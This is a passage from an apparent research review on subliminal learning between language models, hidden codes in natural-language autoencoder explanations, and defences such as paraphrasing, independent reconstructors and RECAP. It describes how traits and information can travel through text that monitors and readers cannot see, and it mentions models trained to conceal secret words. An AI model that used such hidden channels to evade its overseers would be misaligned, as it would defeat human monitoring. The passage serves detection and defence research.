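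The student's steps pointed slightly toward better digit recognition 78% of the time. The average cosine similarity between the steps and that direction was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from every step, the student matched the three outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10%, so the component had produced the whole effect.

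### Disputes about the mechanism

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations. The student then learns a similar direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

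Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they had biased the teacher with a steering vector. When they used a written instruction instead, students acquired the preference without the pattern. The two research groups used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, and the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the numbers convey the trait through accidental connections in the weights. If so, a person could not find a connection to owls by studying the numbers.

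Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubted that the effect was general. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They found that the effect was strongest when this added set was of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context, including the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). One student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

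When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the learning rate for each adapter size in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the peak disappeared and the smallest adapter gave the strongest effect. With it, the student chose cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all weights were trained. Penalizing large weights and training on more data also strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to limits on how freely a student can fit the data, not to LoRA in particular. This is a safety concern because developers might have expected such limits to suppress side effects.

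### Transfer between different models

Shared starting weights make transfer much stronger in some models, but transfer can occur without them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students exceeded every control when teacher and student were the same model, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one student gained 61 points.

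The gap was smaller in OLMo, another model family, where the medians were 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when starting weights and pretraining data differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

Some of this signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, so someone with enough ordinary lists for comparison might detect the bias by counting. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% survived, and Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in larger models.

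Transfer between models is easier with ordinary prose. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that it worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which trained on it, and that it survived even when another model paraphrased every sample. But Feng and colleagues note that, in later checks, people and AI judges could often find subtle traces of the preference in this data. So the transfer may depend on meaning that the filters missed.

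Selecting existing text can have the same result as writing new text. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to pick, from a public collection of 740,000 pairs of answers, the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to flatter the user. All five models trained on the selection became more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that made it, although nobody had written the answers to teach flattery. The search for Z also selects texts by their effect on a model's predictions, so it can produce a biased text without a writer who has the trait.

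### Rewording by the teacher

The experiment closest to the case of a readable background text fixes the meaning and lets the teacher model choose only the wording. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* by Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), a GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences on topics such as microscopes and software updates. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and Gisler and colleagues kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed any that contained words related to dolphins.

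Students trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, while the result for owls was not statistically significant. The teachers also paraphrased insults to their favorite animals, such as a claim that dolphins are bullies. Students trained on those paraphrases still showed a increased preference for dolphins, by 18 points, and for eagles, by 13 points.

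This is strong but not conclusive evidence that wording alone can carry a preference from one copy of a model to another. People did not systematically check the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning may have remained. A second AI judge rejected about 2% of the paraphrases it rechecked.

Rewording by someone other than the teacher is a different test, and accounts of its results conflict. Hadley and Gultepe cite Schrodi and colleagues as showing that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Gisler and colleagues say Schrodi and colleagues reworded the students' task prompts, which reduced the transfer. Neither result shows whether an independent paraphrase of ordinary prose would remove a preference carried only by its wording.

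### Shared weights in the search for Z

Pretraining is expensive, so developers would have a reason to build the model that writes Z, the reader model f and any assistants from one pretrained model. These experiments are a reason to avoid doing so. If the writer has come to favor the snow rule, its description of a wolf-like dog may differ slightly from a neutral writer's, in ways that most affect models built from the same pretrained model. Using separate base models should weaken this signal, but the results from Pythia and OLMo show that some of it may remain.

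Shared weights can also help an inspector. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the number lists, along with the scores of its earlier guesses at the instruction behind them. It never named the animal in 20 runs. Their method, which used the model that had written the lists, worked even on lists from which students had learned almost nothing. They also prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data and the original weights, no other instruction fits as well as the one that produced the data. An unrelated model may therefore judge Z more independently but be worse at detecting what Z contains.

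The comparison is seriously limited because these students train on the text. Their weights change over thousands of examples, while f takes Z as context and learns only from human answers. The theorem requires a gradient step toward the writer's outputs, which f never takes.

A text may still affect a model that reads it without being trained on it. Hadley and Gultepe cite work by Zur and colleagues in which certain numbers made a model more likely to name certain animals. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examines such links in models whose weights stay fixed, and cautions that they do not show what causes transfer through training. If f had such links, the number a background text gives for a husky's weight could shift predictions unrelated to weight.

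If the library Z were too large to fit in a model's input, developers might fine-tune an assistant on it instead. The assistant would then be a student in Cloud's sense, and if it shared a base model with the model that wrote Z, it could acquire preferences that appear nowhere in the text.

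## Natural-language autoencoders and the pressure to encode

In subliminal learning, training doesn't reward the teacher model for encoding its preference for owls in the numbers it generates. But hidden content can raise the training score when one network converts an input into another form and a second network has to recover the input from it. Researchers first saw this with images.

### A photograph inside a map

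In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained an image translator on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps and another turned the maps back into photographs. The training penalized maps that didn't look real and any difference between the original photograph and the rebuilt one.

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the same map fits many photographs. But the second network rebuilt a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked solid gray. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in patches like this one. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map disrupted the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

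Chu and colleagues could also make the second network produce a photograph of their choice from almost any map, with changes to the map too small to see. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to the faint signal. Both networks contributed to the code, and the penalty for unrealistic maps did not prevent it because the maps still looked realistic.

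### One training step

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a similar round trip with text in the middle. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model). People can't read these numbers, so the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built a tool that describes activations in English.

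A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text z, called an explanation. The reconstructor, AR, reads only z and estimates h. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

E‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the average squared distance between the original activation and the estimate. One training step goes as follows.

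1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each explanation, and the squared distance to the original is the error.
3. The reconstructor's weights move one gradient step toward a smaller error. This is ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as the correct answers.
4. The verbalizer's weights move so that explanations with smaller errors become more likely. The error can't pass back through discrete words as a gradient, so this update uses reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as the reward.

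The last two updates happen at the same time, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as fixed. Over many steps, however, the two models adapt to each other, and they can develop a private code that nobody planned. Suppose the verbalizer happens to write "formal" slightly more often than "official" when the activation comes from a legal text. The regression fits this pattern, so the reconstructor's estimate moves toward legal texts whenever the explanation contains "formal". That raises the reward for writing "formal" about legal texts, so the verbalizer does it more often.

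Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after initial supervised training. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of reinforcement learning for the three Claude models they studied.

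### What the loss does not require

The paper points out that nothing in this objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. An argument that isn't in the paper shows why. A verbalizer that writes clear English could instead replace every word with another from a fixed one-to-one list, and the reconstructor could reverse the replacements before reading the text. The text would be gibberish, but the loss would be the same, so the loss can't favor English over a cipher.

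The score doesn't require the explanation to be true either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may already be enough to identify the activation. Replacing the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation. Chalnev (2026), who independently developed nearly the same method, describes the same problem in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The reward goes to any text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original one.

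Some true and informative statements about an activation earn no reward because they don't reduce the reconstruction error. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point in any of four directions, labeled north, east, south and west. Saying that the activation lies on the east–west line rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the reconstructor's best single guess and its expected error stay the same.

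An activation contains far more than an explanation has room to state. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation. At the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues measured in stories, that is about 480 bits, or roughly one bit for every seven numbers in a Qwen activation. This rough calculation exaggerates the shortage because the numbers are partly redundant, but an FVE below 0.8 still means that the reconstructions miss more than a fifth of the variance in the activations. Like the network that drew the maps, the verbalizer could raise its score by encoding information in choices of wording that don't yet carry any.

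### What kept the explanations readable

The first protection was the initialization. An unmodified language model responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to estimate the activations from the summaries. The verbalizer kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings through the rest of training.

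In early experiments without this initialization, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE increased. This is the paper's clearest evidence that reconstruction can improve while the text becomes unreadable.

The second protection was a penalty for drifting from the starting model. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, the penalty uses the KL divergence to compare the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after initialization. Gibberish incurs a large penalty because the starting model would almost never have written it, but a choice between common synonyms adds little. The penalty therefore protects better against visible nonsense than against a code in fluent prose.

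Neither protection ensures that the content is sound. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different initializations reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility. So the starting summaries influence how plausible the final text is, and good reconstruction doesn't make up for bad starting summaries.

The protections also didn't fully preserve writing quality, which declined steadily over training. Part of the decline may come from using a logarithmic transformation of the error in the verbalizer's reward. In informal experiments without the transformation, training was slower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially better at the same FVE.

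Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimization would probably produce steganography, by which they here mean strings of tokens that people can't interpret, but they have not observed it in their runs. Anyone would notice such strings. They tested separately for information hidden in text that still reads normally.

### Tests of rewording

If the reconstructor relied on particular words or their order, rewording or reordering an explanation would lower the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the bullet points in explanations, paraphrased them, and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. The French result is the most persuasive because translation replaces nearly every word, which should break any code that depends on English synonyms.

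Two other changes also lowered the FVE substantially, possibly by more later in training. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Both remove information, so the paper reasonably doesn't count them as clear evidence of steganography. But the drop after removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor uses statements that can't all be true.

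An explanation that Lek and colleagues quote shows how this might work. The source text says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but each contains the letters "ell", as "Grizzell" does, and a reconstructor might get closer to the right activation from the three together than from any one. Nobody appears to have tested this on the example.

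Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, expecting to find a private dialect. A model that had taken no part in the NLA's training reworded the explanations for 60 conversations without changing their claims. The median rewrite moved the reconstructor's estimate 2.1% as far as substituting the explanation of a different conversation would. Shuffling all the words in an explanation moved the estimate 15.2% as far. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the NLA's two models share concerns word order, but shuffling also destroys grammar, so much of that movement may come from lost meaning.

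Unlike the median rewrite, about 5% of the rewrites moved the estimate by more than 25%, although an AI judge had found that they kept the meaning, and a person could not identify them by reading. Rewrites by the outside model also did somewhat more damage than the verbalizer's own word substitutions when both changed a similar amount of text. The outside model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model the NLA was built from, so any convention that the models inherited from pretraining could have survived the rewrite. Given the results on subliminal learning, a test with an unrelated model would be more convincing.

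Together, the two papers give fairly good evidence that these NLAs encode little information in their wording. They give much less evidence about how much the NLAs encode in the meaning, which rewording leaves intact.

### False details that help

Explanations often contain confabulations, which are fluent claims that don't match the text the model was processing. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighboring tokens were also more reliable.

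They then deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These differences were noisy, but they indicate that related false details help the reconstruction. The name of the wrong chronicle, for example, still places the activation near other texts about Korean history. Chalnev's verbalizer made similar substitutions. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, it wrote about Sarah giving away marbles.

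In one sense this is an example of the meaning channel, since a false claim misleads a literal reader but helps the reconstructor. It isn't necessarily a private code, because anyone who expects such errors can read the explanation for its theme, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, and learn that the passage concerns Korean history. It would be hidden content in the full sense only if the choice between two equally wrong chronicles gave the reconstructor information that no outside reader could work out. Testing for that requires knowing what each activation contains, as in the template-based texts of *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

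In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the explanations' assertions. The explanations were still highly informative about the text, since a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so both findings may be right. Neither supports the hope that better reconstruction would gradually remove false claims. Lek and colleagues' variant, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for conveying the whole range of activations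 that fit an explanation instead of a single best guess. It limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

The reconstructor is poor at detecting whether a single claim is false. Denamganaï changed one claim in each explanation, for instance from "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance. The reconstructor's estimate from the original was closer to the true activation than its estimate from the altered version in only 60% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The false versions increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The comparison is uneven because the paraphrases changed more words, but it shows that rewording an explanation can increase the error more than making one of its claims false.

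### Information in the ordinary meaning

Other experiments show that the reconstructor responds to the ordinary meanings of words. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two estimates to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. These results don't rule out additional hidden content, but a pure cipher would not have produced them.

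The explanations also help auditors that were not trained with the pair. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a game in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

Torrielli and colleagues examined where this kind of information appears in a transcript under audit. They generated 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in transcripts from four open models. A separate language model then judged, from each explanation alone, whether it concerned a given threat. In one dataset, where an attacker had planted instructions in the text, explanations for tokens inside those instructions were judged to concern the threat 13 to 66 times as often as explanations for tokens elsewhere.

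Useful explanations cluster at a few positions. On three of four datasets, auditors who read the explanations at 5% of positions would find a relevant one at least 95.8% as often as if they had read them all. On one of those three, randomly chosen positions worked as well. The best guide to which positions to read was usually the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. Measurements from inside the model usually did worse.

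Torrielli and colleagues also applied the verbalizers to models separately trained to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). On identical text, explanations named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizers had never trained on these modified models, and the text didn't contain the words, so the information must have come from the activations. The explanations stated it in plain English, but the study did not measure which words the reconstructor relies on, so they could also carry a hidden message.

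### How the objective differs from Christiano's

Both NLAs and imitative generalization score a text by what a model can predict from it. But an NLA's reconstructor trains on the correct answer at every step, which Christiano's rule forbids for the reader model f. The reconstructor is similar in this way to the picking models that learned alongside the writer in Lazaridou and colleagues' games.

No person's prediction enters the NLA's loss, so a convention that people can't follow raises the loss only through the drift penalty. That penalty takes the place of the human prior, but it depends on how readily the starting verbalizer would have written the same words, not on whether people believe the claims. A sentence about the wrong Korean chronicle could add very little to the penalty, while a historian asked whether it was true might reject it at once.

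The verbalizer also writes a new message for every activation, so it can reuse a useful convention many times, and each regression step trains the reconstructor to decode it. The search for Z produces one text for all of D, and f gets no such training if developers follow Christiano's rule. For these reasons, NLAs should be under more pressure to develop a private code than imitative generalization would be, so the small effects of rewording are modestly reassuring about background texts.

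The search for Z, however, can try millions of wordings of the same background text and keep the one that best exploits f's existing mistakes. NLA training gives little information about that danger, because it never spends so much effort on a single text. The verbalizer has to write each explanation in one pass, for an activation it may never have received before.

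## Private codes found in explanations with known true content

Rewording an explanation preserves its claims, so it can't reveal a private code in which, for example, a verbalizer and reconstructor could use "market" to mean a forest. Such a code is easier to find when the correct content of each explanation is known. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Hiskias Dingeto therefore trained small language models on artificial stories and compared NLA explanations with a complete record of each story's content.

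### Stories built from slots

A program wrote each story by filling five slots in a fixed template and adding random filler sentences. The slots are a name (20 options), a place (12), an object (12), an activity (8) and an ending (8). Dingeto trained eight-layer models from scratch on 120,000 stories, then trained NLAs to explain the activation at one fixed point in each story. A second scenario, set in a marketplace, has a customer, a shop, an item, a payment and an outcome.

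The NLA reads the activation after the name, place and object have appeared in the story, but before the activity and ending. A language model reads from left to right and the program fills the slots at random, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending. The name appears again later in the story, so retaining it helps the model predict the text. The place and object don't appear again, and they are partly lost from the activation.

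The verbalizer still gives a value for all five slots, because its initial training used descriptions of whole stories. It can't determine the true activity or ending, so it can use those two slots as a code for anything that improves the reconstruction, such as information about the filler sentences. By this report's own calculation from the sizes of the lists, those two slots carry 6 bits, and the name, place and object carry another 11.5.

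### Grounded claims and true claims

The reconstruction score r is the cosine similarity between the original activation and the rebuilt one, rescaled so that mismatched pairs average 0 and a perfect match scores 1. To test a claim, Dingeto replaces its key word with another from the same list and runs the reconstructor again. The drop in score is

Δr = r(explanation) − r(explanation with one claim changed)

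A claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, 0.05 in the example below. Grounding measures only whether the reconstruction depends on the claim, so the claim's truth must be checked separately against the record of the story. A grounded but false claim is the sign of a code, because the reconstructor relies on a word that is wrong about the story. The code is private if only that verbalizer and reconstructor share the convention.

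In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94, with these results for its five claims:

| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop when changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | false, grounded |
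| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

"Shell" is an ordinary confabulation that doesn't affect the reconstruction. "Mia" is correct but hardly affects the reconstruction here. "Market", "mirror" and "paint" are wrong, yet changing any of them makes the reconstruction worse. "Paint" matters most, even though the activation can't contain the activity. The word must carry some other information that the reconstructor uses, which the study does not identify.

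The remaining combination, grounded and true, appears in another NLA's explanation of the same story. This NLA describes a model that Dingeto trained with the remedy discussed below. The explanation correctly named Mia, the forest and the compass, and changing any one of them lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33. It also correctly said that Mia was juggling, but changing that word made no difference to the score, so the activity was a lucky guess from eight possibilities.

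Both explanations read as simple summaries of a story. Someone who had not seen the story would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

### Codes in every standard run

Codes developed in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three on the stories and two on the marketplace. In the coded slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80.

The share of claims that are both grounded and false must be at least as large as this gap. If 85% of the claims in a slot are grounded and 15% are true, at least 70% must be grounded and false, because at most 15% can be both grounded and true. By this reasoning, at least 30% to 80% of the claims in the coded slots had the pattern of "market" and "mirror".

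In the marketplace, one code filled a slot whose content the activation could not hold. Missing information is not enough to explain the results for other slots. Dingeto fitted probes, simple linear classifiers that predict a fact directly from an activation. Some marketplace slots were 55% to 72% decodable with these probes, but the verbalizer produced the correct content only 15% to 26% of the time.

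Even for the slot that the activation retained best, claims were true 44% of the time in one run and 96% in another, while the share of grounded claims stayed between 76% and 88%. Chance early in training seems to partly determine whether the verbalizer's words keep their English meaning.

### Replacing the reconstructor

A false claim could be grounded because of something any good reader would pick up. To test this, Dingeto gave the same explanations to an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded.

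The selective loss points to a private convention, because an independent reconstructor that was simply a weaker reader would have depended less on the true claims too. Suppose a story is set in a forest but the explanation says it is set in a market. A reconstructor that takes "market" literally will rebuild the activation of a market story. If someone changes "market" to "school", it will rebuild the activation of a school story, which is on average just as far from that of the forest story, so the score should barely change. The score drops consistently only if the reconstructor has learned to associate "market" with something true of the activation.

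The independent reconstructor might also have failed because it had been trained on differently phrased sentences. To test this, Dingeto trained another one on descriptions that shared only the slot words and differed in phrasing and slot order. The results stayed within about 0.05 across three seeds (training runs with different random starting conditions), so the phrasing was not the cause. The test resembles the steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues defined.

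Comparing grounding with truth can find only codes made of false claims. In the sandbox, the verbalizer has one word for each slot, so using that word for a code usually means giving up the true value. In free prose, a verbalizer could encode a message through its choice of which true details to report, as the models did with true captions in the games of Lazaridou and colleagues. Every claim would be grounded and true. An independent reconstructor could still expose the code, because it would rebuild the activation less well from the same text.

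### The released Qwen autoencoder

Dingeto also audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,517 specific claims from its explanations of web text. The explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%.

The result depends on changing exactly one claim at a time. One language model Dingeto tried as an editor did this in only 68% of cases. It often rewrote nearby text, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The audit used a different model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

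This NLA passes the reconstruction test in a different way from those in the sandbox. A private code requires a reconstructor that depends on false claims, but this reconstructor depended detectably on very few specific claims, true or false. It relied on the general subject and type of text. The score fell only to 0.75 when a model paraphrased the explanations, but to 0.04 when Dingeto masked their content words. Denamganaï found something similar in a released NLA for the same model. Explanations edited to make one claim false still identified the right activation among 40 candidates 95% of the time, as often as the originals did.

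Another reason for the missing specifics is that most of the details the verbalizer got wrong were probably not available to it at that point in the model. After correction for chance, probes recovered only about 6% of specific facts from the Qwen activations, compared with about 18% for gist.

Dingeto describes the 2% figure as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives about 7.5%, but this correction is crude because the control tested topics rather than specific claims.

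Changing one claim at a time can also miss the combined effect of several details. If an explanation names three people from the same dynasty, a reconstructor can still work out the text's subject without any one of the names. A forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), reports an experiment on 400 descriptions from an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90% of the specific details were unsupported by the source text. Replacing all of them with other details of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The difference was larger for Anthropic's public NLAs, at 0.394 against 0.103.

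So false details may carry much more of the score than the 2% suggests. But they may only convey the subject, like the name of the wrong Korean chronicle. One of the post's examples replaces "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", which changes the topic from maps to payments, so any literal reader would rebuild the wrong kind of activation. The post describes work on one model by one author, who did not try an independent reconstructor.

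### Training the model that the explanations describe

Dingeto tried two obvious repairs before the proposed remedy. The first rewarded the Qwen verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward increased, but a separate audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged sentences, which changed what the reward counted. The second trained the target model, the one whose activations the NLA explains, to make its activations more like their reconstructions. This erased from the activations whatever the reconstructions had left out, and even newly fitted probes could no longer find it.

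The remedy, called RECAP, also trains the target model, but on facts from outside the NLA. It adds small linear classifiers, called heads, that read the activation and predict chosen facts, such as the place in a story. The target model and the heads together minimize

language-modeling loss + w × prediction loss of the heads

where w sets how much the heads matter. The first term rewards predicting text well, and the second rewards keeping the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. The heads read activations directly, so there is no text between them and the model in which a code could develop. Since the heads and the model might still adapt to each other, Dingeto measures success with separate probes.

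In the sandbox, these probes decoded the chosen slots perfectly, and the language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on these models almost always stated the chosen facts correctly, and the claims were also grounded for the independent reconstructor. No codes appeared in five runs. Most activities and endings in the verbalizer's text were still made up, but they did not affect the reconstructor's output.

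One possible reason is that once the name, place and object dominate an activation, true words rebuild it almost completely, and a false word in any of those slots increases the reconstruction error. This can't be the full explanation, because in tests on one scenario with one seed, protecting a single slot was enough to prevent codes in all of them. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the unprotected slots, and the paper does not isolate the mechanism.

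The result was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. Dingeto continued training the model with heads for 64 common words. This raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero, while heads for 512 words raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. With the 64 heads, 44% of a new verbalizer's claims about which words were in the recent text were true, up from 6% without heads. But the share of claims that were grounded also rose, from 48% to 78%, so the gap between the two shares narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points, and at least a third of the claims were still grounded but false.

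On Pythia, the probes were more reliable than the explanations. Dingeto had an adversary replace true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. A probe separated the true words from the false ones with a score of 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The benefit did not cover words outside the chosen set, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps when training continued without the heads. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit.

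Dingeto argues for training the target model because changes to the NLA alone, including a direct reward for truth on Pythia, did not work. Such rewards have worked better on larger models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially improved accuracy on Qwen3-8B by adding 50 training iterations in which a language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized false ones. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and noncommittal. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* rewarded names and numbers that appeared in the source text. Their share rose from 12% to 42%, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

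These rewards make explanations more accurate, but neither study tested for private codes. A reward for truth discourages the verbalizer from using "market" to signal a forest, but the verbalizer could still choose among true statements according to a private convention.

RECAP has no direct counterpart for a background text in prose, because such a text does not describe a model's activations. It could apply to Barnes's annotated network. Developers might train that network to keep "ears" and "tail" decodable, then use probes to check the annotations. They would need correct labels for these features, which people can provide for dogs but perhaps not for the concepts needed for questions whose answers nobody can check.

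### From small models to large ones

The sandbox shows that training for reconstruction alone can give ordinary sentences a private meaning, without any reward for concealment. This happened in all five runs, which is convincing evidence that it happens readily in these conditions. The result is weak evidence of how often it happens in large models, because the sandbox makes codes unusually easy to form. The story vocabulary has only 60 slot words, the same few positions recur in every explanation, and the verbalizer has to fill two of them with values it has no way to determine.

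The Pythia experiments partly connect these results to real text. The verbalizer made many claims that were grounded but false, both with and without RECAP. But the audit measured grounding only with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, so it can't show whether their convention was private. Most of the Pythia experiments also used a single seed.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows that, for a larger model, the reconstruction score depends little on whether the explanations are true. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B from altered starting summaries. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, training removed that sentence within 100 iterations, because a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. False statements that varied with the text remained. An NLA that started from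 them reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the source text correctly, and those words may account for most of the score. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. The second is that the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. Such a pattern would resemble the sandbox codes, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

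Other evidence suggests that large NLAs depend less on private meanings. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* cites a test in which a language model wrote descriptions from the source text without seeing the activation. The reconstructor did about as well with these as with the verbalizer's explanations, so it can evidently use plain descriptions written by another model.

The most useful experiment not yet done is to replace a large NLA's reconstructor with one trained separately. Researchers could do this without knowing the true content of any activation. They would train the new reconstructor on descriptions from other writers, check that it reconstructs activations from those descriptions as well as the original does, and then compare the two on the verbalizer's own explanations. If the original did much better on these, that would be evidence of a private code, even if every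 claim in the explanations were true.

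## Paraphrasing and other defenses

Paraphrasing can prevent a private code from forming, whereas replacing the model that reads a text can only expose a code that already exists. If the reader model f only ever reads paraphrases of a background text, the search gains nothing by choosing one wording over another.

### Scoring restatements instead of the text

An independent writer, either a person or a language model, restates each candidate Z in new words and keeps its claims. If Z′ is one such restatement, the search now maximizes

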